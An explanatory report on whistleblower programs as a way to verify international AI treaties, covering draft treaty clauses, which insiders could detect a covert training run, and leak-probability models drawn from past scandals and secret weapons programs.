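# Whistleblowing by AI Lab Employees as a Way to Verify International AI Agreements

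## What would it mean to make insider reports part of AI treaty verification?

Researchers have proposed several methods for verifying international agreements on artificial intelligence, including whistleblowing by employees of AI laboratories. Verification means checking that every party to an agreement follows its rules. An insider is anyone whose work gives them non-public knowledge of an AI project, such as a researcher, contractor, supplier or official. Insiders become whistleblowers when they deliberately report a suspected violation to someone able to act on it. Under the proposal, the treaty itself would provide for an international inspectorate to receive these reports and legal protection for the people who make them.

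Suppose an engineer works for a company in a country that has signed a treaty banning the largest training runs. The company has declared to the inspectorate that one of its data centers only serves existing models to customers. While tracing a fault there, the engineer finds that several thousand of the chips have spent the past six weeks training a new model, in a run well above the treaty's limit. The building looks unchanged in satellite images. The engineer can tell a manager, who may already know, a domestic regulator, which may have approved the run, or a journalist. If the treaty included a whistleblower channel, the engineer could also report to a body that answers to the other signatories as well as the engineer's own country.

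### What a treaty might limit, and how anyone would check

States have not settled what such a treaty would limit, but one group has drafted a full text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. The draft prohibits training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Since better software can make up for missing computing power, the draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and chips. It also forbids anyone to keep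 more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, lists milder rules that states could agree to, such as regular tests for dangerous capabilities, public disclosure of every frontier model, shared access to the best models and limits on military ones. Whatever the rule, they divide the checking into two jobs. Verifiers must confirm that the computing a state declared was what the state claims, and that no large-scale computing has gone undeclared, either in hidden data centers or in known ones, as in the engineer's case.

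Undeclared work is the harder of the two to rule out. A government can show inspectors one building, but it can't prove that there isn't a second. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report led from Oxford: a state may give a credible account of what one team did and still be unable to show that no other team is doing something else. The same chips can also run almost any computation, so an outsider can learn little about the work inside a data center from its size. The people who run the data center do know what work it does, which is the basic case for bringing them into verification.

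### Reports, interviews, leaks and espionage

An interview, a leak to the press or a spy could reveal the same fact as the engineer's report, and writers on verification do not always distinguish them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) at one point groups spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews together as human intelligence. But the differences matter for treaty design because each route requires something different of the suspected state.

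Baker and colleagues distinguish whistleblowing from interviews by intent. A whistleblower discloses a violation deliberately, while employees being interviewed may reveal one by accident, because it is hard for colleagues to keep an agreed story consistent. The inspectorate also chooses whom to interview and when, whereas a whistleblower may come forward unprompted to report a site nobody suspected.

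A leak to the press exposes information to everyone, including people who should not see a company's trade secrets, and a newspaper has no power to enter a data center. Baker and colleagues instead envision narrow, non-public programs that a state might agree to in advance. An employee could describe the violation and where to look for proof, but could not hand over the model or its code.

A state would not agree to espionage, in which another country's intelligence service seeks secrets for its own country's use. The main advantage of espionage is that it doesn't require consent, whereas a full whistleblower program does, because the suspected state has to let its own people meet foreign verifiers in private.

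### How the proposals have treated whistleblowers

In the earliest of the main proposals, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues described ten methods. They classed whistleblowers, along with satellites and customs data, as "national technical means", the arms-control term for methods a state can use without the other side's permission. They advised governments to offer whistleblowers legal protection, job support, anonymous channels and payment for information that proves correct, and to cooperate across borders. They also expected violators to keep the organisation small and secretive or physically block employees from contacting anyone. To counter this, they proposed regular face-to-face meetings between employees and verifiers, an idea they credit to Mauricio Baker. But these meetings need the suspected state's cooperation, so whistleblowing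 that depends on them does not fit the definition of national technical means.

Scher and Thiergart were more confident in a November 2024 report. Even assuming that the violator was a determined, well-resourced state, they judged whistleblower programs "likely a key part" of verifying a treaty. They rated the programs as highly feasible and estimated that preparing them would take less than a year, while most of the other mechanisms in their report needed years of research first. They also valued the flexibility of human sources. Technical methods tend to confirm narrow claims about a model, but an employee can tell an inspector whether a company is honouring a loosely worded safety commitment. Much of this argument is about readiness, however, and a program that is quick to set up can still fail to catch any violators.

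In July 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on personnel (whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence). They rated whistleblower programs "implementation-ready" but of "unclear effectiveness", because the result depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. They worked out the design in more detail than anyone before them, with a table of which staff would know about which violation and a plan for routine visits to a secure building where employees could speak unobserved. Their best argument for including whistleblowers is that insider reports can make the other layers harder to defeat, even where they are not the main safeguard. A state that wants to defeat monitoring built into chips, for example, needs people to find the flaws, tamper with the hardware or alter a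 design at the factory, and each of those people could report it.

Harack and colleagues made the sceptical case in the same month. They grant that a reasonable program is imaginable, in which a designated group of staff, certain to know the relevant facts, each travel regularly to a neutral site where they can speak without fear. But a government could hide the covert project from everyone in the group. It could also fill the project with people it trusts, or privately threaten them and their families. To show that it had done none of these things, it would again have to prove a negative. They also raise a security objection, that foreign verifiers who talk to staff at a sensitive site may learn far more than the treaty entitles them to. They suggest that the theoretical ideal might be a single yes or no from each person, pooled before anyone sees the total. They conclude that whistleblower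 programs can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not for militaries or secret government projects.

That conclusion comes from a report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, and it places the engineer in a middle position. A commercial company in a country with a free press is closer to the open end. If the same chips were on a military base with a vetted crew, the objection would apply in full.

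*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms, ranks whistleblowers first for finding covert projects, and says that they and intelligence gathering "would likely be the most effective methods" for that purpose. This can be reconciled with the seemingly opposite conclusion of Harack and colleagues, because Scher was comparing whistleblowers with search warrants, sting operations and polygraphs, while Harack and colleagues were asking whether a state could rely on whistleblowers for its security. The best available way to detect secret projects might still miss most of them. Neither side has detection rates to support its position. Scher describes his ranking as an informal assessment of costs and benefits, and the earlier papers rely on precedent from other fields, expert interviews and reasoning about what a violator would do.

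A count of endorsements needs some care for the same reason. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found whistleblower protections in five, the same 2024 and 2025 works already described. Aaron Scher is an author of three of them, including the report by Harack and colleagues, which discusses the idea mainly to explain its limits.

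### The whistleblower clause in Article X

Article X of the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues protects anyone who "in good faith" gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. Examples include concealed chips, undeclared data centers, prohibited training or research, and false declarations. The clause covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers, along with family members and close associates who help or are at risk. So the engineer would qualify without being a safety specialist or having proof.

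An insider may report to the treaty's own technical body or to any state that has signed. An engineer in Shenzhen could report to the American government, or one in San Francisco to the Chinese government, and the treaty would count either as a protected whistleblower. Most countries would now treat such reporting as close to espionage.

Signatories must prohibit and prevent retaliation, which the draft defines to include dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation, threats, prosecution and imprisonment. Any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure is void, including terms in non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements. The ban on prosecution probably matters more than the one on contract terms, because a state running a covert project would use its secrecy laws first. Governments would have to add an exception to those laws to comply.

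The technical body must maintain secure, confidential reporting channels, with anonymity for those who want it, and each state must set up a domestic channel that connects to them. States must also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with travel documents and safe transit. The drafters cite as a precedent the CIA Act of 1949, which let the United States admit up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families. They concede that the 1951 Refugee Convention might need an amendment for AI whistleblowing to clearly count as grounds for asylum.

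Under the draft treaty, mistreating a whistleblower or revealing their identity without authority is itself a violation. The draft's Executive Council, which begins with the United States and China as its members, could respond by demanding extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or by calling for sanctions. Making mistreatment a violation may be the clause's most useful feature, because other states can often see an arrest or a sudden dismissal when they cannot see a training run. They could object to the mistreatment before anyone had established whether the report was true. Nuclear safeguards offer no equivalent, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects an informant from a government determined to retaliate.

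Article X of the draft has a serious flaw because two of its paragraphs conflict. One requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when strictly necessary. A later one requires it to pass everything it receives to both the United States and China. Read literally, the later paragraph would require the body to send a Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese project to Beijing. The article doesn't specify which rule prevails.

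The drafters considered compensating whistleblowers but left it out, noting that governments might see it as paying citizens to defect on their own countries. A separate version of *Article X* has almost the same whistleblower terms, but it lets a majority of the council order an inspection prompted by a report, while the fuller draft requires consensus.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No binding international limit on frontier training runs appears to exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledged in late 2025 that the political will for their agreement was missing, and Scher's June 2026 paper still treats such a treaty as uncertain. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it does not cap training or cover national security activities.

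Domestic law has moved further. California has SB 53, and the European Union has a reporting tool run by the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is pending in the US Congress.

| Measure | Who can report, and what | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents; a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with power to act | In force since January 2026 |
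| AI Office tool (EU) | People with a professional link to a model provider; suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act | The AI Office, anonymously if they wish | Open since November 2025 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Employees and contractors; breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor | Bill introduced in May 2025 |

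The California law protects fewer people than its reputation suggests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The engineer who came across a training run while tracing a fault would probably not qualify for the act's special protection, because risk assessment was not part of the job.

The federal bill would reach more people, but it had not become law by late summer 2026. In August, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) was still urging Congress to widen the proposals before it. In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was likely soon. Sayidali and colleagues also explain that ordinary whistleblower law helps little in this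 field because it protects people who report lawbreaking. The 13 current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who signed an open letter in June 2024 were worried about risks that no law yet prohibited. A treaty would partly close that gap, because once a state had written the ban on large training runs into its own law, the engineer would be reporting an offence.

Still, none of the three is a treaty channel. Each sends the report to an authority within the same jurisdiction, and none requires that authority to tell another state. They protect employees against retaliation by employers, but don't offer asylum to someone threatened by their own government. The European tool comes closest, because its reports go to an authority above the member states and because the AI Act requires providers to notify the Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But the AI Act regulates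 what companies put on the European market, and it exempts systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither SB 53 nor the bill gives an American engineer a recipient outside the United States for a report about a training run that the US government ordered.

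## Which treaty violations could insiders see?

The engineer found the hidden training run by accident, but many other employees would have seen some part of it. Baker and colleagues sort violations into three classes: declarations that are false or admit to forbidden work; undeclared work on a known cluster (a set of linked chips), as in the engineer's case; and clusters that a company or state never declares.

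Baker and colleagues list the kinds of staff who would know about each class of violation. A false declaration involves the fewest: the researchers and engineers on the project, the officials who order or coordinate the deception, and any specialists who trick the technical monitoring. Undeclared work on a known cluster also involves the people who manage the cluster. Undeclared chips involve the people who build, supply, maintain and guard the site, along with purchasing, finance and legal staff. The paper assumes that a rational violator picks whichever class is hardest to detect. A whistleblower program that covered undeclared chips well but false declarations badly would therefore push violators towards false declarations.

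Adding more kinds of witness does not always improve the evidence, because some workers see less of a violation than others. An electrician at a hidden site may see only a building with a large power supply, while an engineer who alters a test result knows exactly what is wrong with it. Baker and colleagues name the jobs but don't describe what each person would see, so the observations in the table are inferences from how companies ordinarily run data centers.

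| Violation | Worker | What the worker would probably see | How conclusive on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| False declaration | Evaluation engineer | Test results that reveal a dangerous capability, and a milder version sent to the inspectorate | High, if the engineer has seen both versions |
| False declaration | Training engineer | Logs that someone edited after the run, or one long run entered as several short ones | High, if the original logs survive |
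| False declaration | Monitoring specialist | Instructions to disguise one kind of computation as another | Very high; authorised security testing is the main innocent explanation |
| Undeclared use of known chips | Researcher | A new model that improves week by week | High on what is happening, low on where |
| Undeclared use of known chips | Cluster administrator | A job scheduler (software that assigns work to chips) giving thousands of chips to one job for weeks | Medium; a large permitted job could look similar |
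| Undeclared use of known chips | Customer-service engineer | Too few chips for the declared traffic, or unexpectedly slow responses | Low; faults and poor planning have the same effect |
| Undeclared use of known chips | Facilities technician | Power and cooling loads that stay flat overnight | Low; some permitted work also runs all night |
| Undeclared chips | Purchasing or finance officer | Invoices for AI servers delivered to an unfamiliar address | Medium; high if the address is missing from the declarations |
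| Undeclared chips | Cooling or electrical supplier | An order for several megawatts of cooling for a "warehouse" | Low to medium; other kinds of computing need the same equipment |
| Undeclared chips | Hardware technician | Working chips that company records list as destroyed | High |

The treaty's records would make some of these observations more conclusive. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each state to file a register of its clusters and update it at least every 90 days. It must list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States must give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and even a broken chip counts as working until the inspectorate certifies its destruction. So a technician who finds a supposedly destroyed chip in a running server has found a violation, whatever the company is using it for.

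Insiders matter most for undeclared sites, because other methods miss the small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. The treaty's drafters calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in about twelve days, while drawing about a tenth of the power at which satellites could reliably find it. Sales records don't account for every chip either. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

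They also point out that smaller sites, which are harder to detect by satellite, employ fewer people who could report them. But hiding a site can create new witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater to escape satellites. It might have to hire one of the few companies that have done this before, and that company's staff could report it. Building underground would avoid the need for those specialists, but would probably still cost more and involve more people than an ordinary building.

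### A training run declared as customer service

Suppose the engineer's company used 4,000 H100s for its six-week hidden run. By the drafters' arithmetic, the run would have passed the treaty's limit on the third day and finished at about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, 14 times the limit.

A researcher on the project knows that the model is new, how large it is and how much text it was trained on. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. For a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens, the total is again about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. The researcher can therefore tell that the run broke the limit, wherever it took place. But researchers often send their jobs to a shared pool of chips, so this one may not know which building the chips were in.

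The cluster administrator knows the building, the chips and the dates, and knows that the scheduler has given one job about four million chip-hours. The administrator can also see heavy traffic between the chips. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much more of this traffic than serving customers does, at least with the methods of 2025. The company might reply that it was only adjusting an existing model. The draft allows up to 10^23 operations for that, which these chips would have finished in about seven hours.

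A finance officer sees the run's cost, which is about $8 million at the $2 per H100-hour that Baker and colleagues assume. The officer may notice that the company charged this to a research budget, although the site supposedly does no research. That is suspicious, but companies also charge costs to the wrong budget by mistake.

The maintenance contractor has the weakest evidence. The contractor has fitted fast cables between the racks and noticed that the power load hardly drops at night, when customer demand usually falls. A busy service with customers around the world could explain both.

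An inspector can prove the violation by comparing the declaration with what the researcher and administrator report. The researcher knows what the company trained, the administrator knows where, and the two can match their accounts by the job's name and dates. Their separate estimates of the job's size should also agree. Evidence from the finance officer and contractor makes it harder for the company to claim that someone forged the scheduler's records, since a forgery would not explain the bill or the electricity use.

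Hiding the run would also involve people who did not work on it. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. To hide the run in that registry, the company would have to invent four million chip-hours of customer requests. The engineers who run the service for customers know how much traffic there was, and could recognise the false figure if they saw it.

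### Evidence that a worker does not recognise

Usually, though, insiders would not see their company's declaration, because companies would file declarations confidentially and few employees would have a reason to read them. The draft treaty requires the register to describe the connections between chips, partly because slow connections can make a cluster unsuitable for training. If the company declared slow cables, for example, the contractor's job sheet would contradict the declaration, but the contractor would think of the job sheet as a record of a routine repair.

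Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors let employees check the declarations that concern their own work. They describe a fairly low-tech way to do this without exposing the company's secrets:

1. The company loads information such as its training code and its division of chips among projects onto a personal computer.
2. The inspectorate takes a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, to confirm that the company has made the same claims elsewhere.
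3. An employee reads the relevant parts while representatives of the company and the inspectorate supervise from where neither can see the screen.

The inspectorate knows that the employee has read the declaration, and the company knows that no inspector has read its code. Keeping the company's representative away from the screen also makes the employee harder to intimidate. In the example, the administrator would need to read only the line that lists six weeks of customer service on all 4,000 chips.

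Inspectors could instead ask the employee for a fact that should match the declaration, such as which cables the contractor fitted. This probably gives stronger evidence, because the employee answers without knowing what the company claimed. It also reveals more to the inspectors, so Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on the permitted questions beforehand.

Neither method works on an employee who is willing to lie or who believes a cover story. If managers had told the administrator that the job was a huge batch of customer requests, the declaration would look correct.

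Evidence is limited on whether people who know only part of the story come forward without this kind of help. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. This may mean that people rarely report wrongdoing until they understand it. But the cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, so they would not include someone who reported a puzzling invoice without result.

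### Violations that leave little to see

Some rules would leave even a well-informed insider unsure whether anyone had broken them. The draft treaty restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but permits research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Suppose a team finds a way to train a diagnostic model with half the computing power, and the method would also work for a general chatbot. Everyone on the team knows what they did, but they may honestly disagree about whether it was legal. Scher suggests that organisations register their research plans in advance. A witness would then only have to know whether the team had done research it hadn't registered.

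Other rules depend on intent. The draft also restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade" its computing limits. A company might spread training across several cities to evade those limits or because it ran out of space in one of them, and the code could be identical in both cases. An insider may be the only possible source of proof, but it has to be someone who heard or read a manager's explanation of what the method was for.

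Software changes are hard for insiders to spot because so few people need to take part. One engineer could alter the logging program so that training jobs appear as customer requests, and the administrator would see nothing odd in the scheduler. Hardware changes tend to involve more people. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that altering an existing chip design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. The experts who could find flaws in finished chips are also few. One academic estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers. Inspectors could offer many of them a chance to report, but too many people know how to edit a log for inspectors to do the same with them.

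Small experiments are probably the largest gap. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, behind two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate the operations and hardware its experiments had used. About half of the innovations needed less computing capacity than eight H100s. These include the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, whose inventors used one machine with less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

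Eight H100s fit in one server, and the draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 outside monitored facilities. Scher calls clusters of eight "effectively undetectable". A few colleagues could run the experiments in an office without a cluster administrator, a new power supply or a purchase large enough to attract attention. They might still leave notes and code, since researchers need records of what they have tried, but only someone close to them would know to look for these.

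The figure of one half is uncertain because Barnett's table gives hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. About 14 of those fit within eight H100s, so if the 13 without figures all needed more, the share would fall below two in five. The estimates of total operations cover all 36 innovations and give a similar result. A limit equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would also have allowed about half. Both measures leave out failed experiments that never reached a published paper.

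The hardware used to develop new innovations was also roughly doubling each year. If that continued, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028, which would require a data center and people to run it. But Barnett notes that researchers short of chips might turn to ideas that need fewer of them, and some recent work still needs little hardware. In *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), a complete automated search for better ways to pretrain a language model took thousands of GPU-hours. A server with eight similar chips could run it in less than two months.

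A discovery made on one server may be of little use until someone tests it on a larger cluster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms have made training about 3,360 times more efficient in total, but perhaps only 20 times for models trained with 10^16 operations, because some of the most important advances help large runs much more than small ones. Scher points out that AI developers also report many ideas succeeding in small experiments and then failing in large ones. A covert team would therefore want to test its ideas on more chips, and the larger cluster would bring in administrators, suppliers and maintenance staff. If the team used a declared cluster, inspectors could also catch it by reviewing the training code for unfamiliar methods, as Scher proposes. They could not review code in a data center they didn't know about,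 so they would again depend on someone who worked there or supplied it.

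## How many people must know about a covert training effort, and how likely is one to talk?

The chance that someone reports a covert project depends partly on how many people know about it. The credits in AI companies' papers give a rough idea of the size of research teams. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors three companies listed for models from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI listed 287 people for GPT-4 (85 of them as "core contributors"), Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 (222 core), and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini (712 core).

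The three counts describe past projects, and they aren't strictly comparable because each company decided whom to credit. They also leave out many possible witnesses. OpenAI thanked Microsoft for designing and managing the computers that trained GPT-4, but apparently named none of Microsoft's staff. Builders, maintenance crews and suppliers are probably missing from all three lists. However, a covert team might need fewer researchers than any of these companies credited, because it could copy published methods and would have no customers to serve.

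The table gives rough estimates for two covert projects, each with a research team about the size of GPT-4's. In one, a company hides a training run in a data center it has declared, as the engineer's employer did. In the other, a state builds a secret site for about 10,000 H100s. The range for researchers who know the purpose runs from the number of GPT-4's core contributors to the number of all its listed contributors. The other ranges are guesses based on how companies usually build and staff data centers, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

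| Role | Know the purpose (either project) | See only a part (declared data center) | See only a part (secret site) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering | 85–290 | 0–50 | 0–50 |
| Cluster operation, maintenance and security | 5–20 | 20–100 | 50–200 |
| Construction | 0–5 | 0 | 200–1,500 |
| Supply, purchasing and finance | 0–10 | 5–30 | 50–500 |
| Officials and executives | 10–40 | 5–20 | 10–50 |
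| Total | 100–365 | 30–200 | 310–2,300 |

Most of the extra witnesses at a secret site are builders and suppliers, who are also the least likely to realise there is anything to report. A large supplier does not necessarily add many witnesses. Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker TSMC each have around 100,000 employees, but only a few would deal with any one order.

A smaller site would need almost no builders. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. By the treaty drafters' arithmetic, those chips would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in about four months.

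The Manhattan Project shows that far more people can work on a secret project than know its purpose. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' 2025 article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and most of them didn't know they were working on an atomic bomb until the United States dropped one. The American public didn't know either, but people associated with the program gave the Soviet Union its general outlines and many sensitive technical details, according to the US National Academies. A treaty exists to reassure the other signatories, so by that standard the project failed to keep its secret. The informants were spies rather than whistleblowers, but a few people with the right knowledge did more to expose the project than the many thousands without it.

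### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a way to turn a headcount into a chance of exposure. The aim was to show that some popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would have involved too many people to stay secret. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of leaking it in any one year, the chance L that the secret is out by year t is:

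L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

The term (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep quiet for a year, so one minus that term is the chance that at least one of them leaks. The formula treats this chance as the average number of exposures per year, and the exponential converts it into the probability that at least one exposure has happened by year t. Any leak, deliberate or accidental, ends the secret. When the result is small, it is close to N × p × t, so doubling the number of people, the leak rate or the time roughly doubles the risk.

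Finding p is the difficult part. Grimes estimated it from three American scandals that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's internet surveillance program, PRISM; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods. For each scandal, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and solved the formula for the smallest p that fitted.

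| Scandal | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Chance that one person leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 2.5 in ten thousand |

PRISM and the FBI scandal both lasted six years in this table, so the sixty-fold gap between their leak rates comes entirely from the assumed headcounts, which are very loose. The 30,000 for PRISM is the whole staff of the National Security Agency. For Tuskegee, Grimes used the present-day number of officers in the entire Public Health Service, although a much smaller division ran the study. These were deliberate overestimates. Assuming that more people kept the secret lowers the estimated chance that any one of them would leak it, which favours the conspiracy theories Grimes wanted to refute.

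For a covert AI project that lasts two years, the formula gives these chances of exposure:

| People who know | At the PRISM leak rate | At the FBI leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 65% |

Three hundred is towards the upper end of the estimate of how many people would know the project's purpose, and 3,000 is slightly more than everyone who might have any contact with the secret site. With 3,000 people, a government would consider the secret fairly safe at the lower rate but would expect to be caught at the higher one. Both rates come from the same paper, so the formula can't show whether a large covert project would stay hidden.

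### Problems with the estimate

Better headcounts would probably raise p. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, pointed out that the number who knew about PRISM could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the PRISM leak rate would be a hundred times higher, about 4 in ten thousand, which is above the FBI rate. The FBI rate is also uncertain, because only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis at the centre of that scandal. Counting them alone would raise the rate to about 4 in a thousand, and a covert project of 300 people would then have a 77% chance of exposure within two years. But 28 is probably too few, because the whistleblower's complaints covered the wider laboratory.

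The estimated leak rate also depends on the start date chosen. Grimes dated the FBI case from 1992, when the whistleblower was already writing to superiors about the problems. Dating it from the laboratory's opening in 1932 would cut the rate by more than a factor of ten.

Even if the headcounts and dates were exact, each estimate would have a wide range because it rests on a single exposure. If a secret comes out after six years, the usual 95% confidence interval for its yearly chance of exposure runs from about 0.4% to 46%.

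A more basic problem is that all three secrets came out. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can work out what share of conspiracies fail, because nobody can count the ones that are still secret. A sample of exposed secrets will make people seem more likely to talk than they are. Grimes accepts that this bias may exist but expects the inflated headcounts to outweigh it. That may be right, but the bias means that the lower leak rate, which Grimes presents as the best case for conspirators, isn't a true minimum.

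The cases are also a narrow sample. All three are American, and Robbins notes that two come from law enforcement or the security services, where secrecy is part of the job. Employees of a commercial AI company might be more willing to talk than National Security Agency staff, while people under an authoritarian government might be much less willing. None of the three scandals involved an international inspectorate that offered protection, so we can't use the estimates to tell how much a reporting channel under a treaty would raise p.

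The formula oddly caps the expected number of exposures at one a year, because the term in square brackets can't exceed one. Even if a million people knew a secret and every one of them was certain to talk, the formula would put the chance of exposure in the first year at only 63%. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), has no such limit. For 3,000 people at the FBI leak rate, it gives 77% instead of 65%, while the other three results in the table barely change.

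The ceiling depends on the unit of time. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) kept the lowest leak rate from the 2016 paper but measured time in weeks instead of years, which raised the ceiling to one exposure a week. In the 2016 paper, a secret shared by 714,000 drug-company employees would take 3.2 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. In the 2021 paper, a secret shared by about 887,000 people would take only 45 weeks. The second group is about a quarter larger, which can't account for most of the difference.

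The 2021 paper did correct a separate error that Robbins had criticised. In the original version, the cumulative chance of exposure could fall as conspirators died, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. The correction doesn't affect the results for a team of constant size. But real teams have turnover, and people who leave still know what they did. If a fifth of a 300-person team left and were replaced each year, 420 people would know after two years.

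### People who don't decide independently

The formula treats everyone as equally likely to leak, whatever their colleagues do. But many of the reasons to speak or keep quiet apply to a whole team at once. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" when its members would lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. This can change over time. For example, a new government may reward people for exposing the last one, so an entire team could become more willing to talk after an election, though violent enforcers could still keep them quiet.

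The argument that large projects must leak is weaker if security can stop everyone from speaking at once. If there is a 50% chance that a project's security is tight enough to keep anyone from getting a message out, the chance of exposure is at most 50%, whether 300 or 30,000 people know. Adding witnesses helps only if at least some of them are free to speak.

A leak may also change nothing. Hagen gives examples of apparent confessions to famous crimes that never persuaded the authorities, partly because it is hard to know which confessions to believe. In two of the scandals behind the formula, early complaints also failed to end the secret. Critics raised ethical questions about Tuskegee in the mid-1960s, several years before the story broke in 1972. The FBI whistleblower wrote hundreds of letters between 1992 and 1997 to superiors, who ignored them. The formula assumes that any leak ends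 a secret, so it implies that both should have ended earlier. For a treaty, the relevant probability is that an insider speaks, the inspectorate hears it and somebody acts on it.

Hagen adds that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. This is a serious problem for verifying training limits, because a run can finish quickly. Over the six weeks in the engineer's case, 300 people would have less than a 1% chance of exposing the run, even at the FBI leak rate. If someone reported it a year later, the inspectorate could still punish the company, but the company would already have the model.

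### How long weapons programs stayed hidden

Secret nuclear programs are a closer comparison than the three scandals, since governments ran them and rival states were looking for them. *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), a doctoral dissertation published by RAND, discusses programs in Iraq, South Africa and India that each involved thousands of people and years of coordinated deception. During the 1991 Gulf War, American officials announced that air strikes had crippled a small Iraqi program, but it later proved to be much larger and less damaged than they had thought. South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled a handful of bombs without other countries learning about them. American officials first heard about India's 1998 nuclear test from CNN.

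Under Grimes's formula, a program of 3,000 people would have roughly a 0.5% chance of lasting ten years without exposure at the FBI leak rate, and roughly a 90% chance at the PRISM rate. Three long deceptions by thousands of people fit the PRISM rate much better. However, these cases are well known partly because they surprised people, so they are biased towards successful secrecy, just as Grimes's scandals are biased towards exposure. Many of the people involved may also have known only a small part of the work.

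The secrecy was incomplete in all three countries. American officials knew that each government wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but misjudged its intentions and progress. An AI inspectorate might be able to do more with such partial knowledge. If it knew roughly where a covert project was, it could request a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) without knowing how far the work had progressed.

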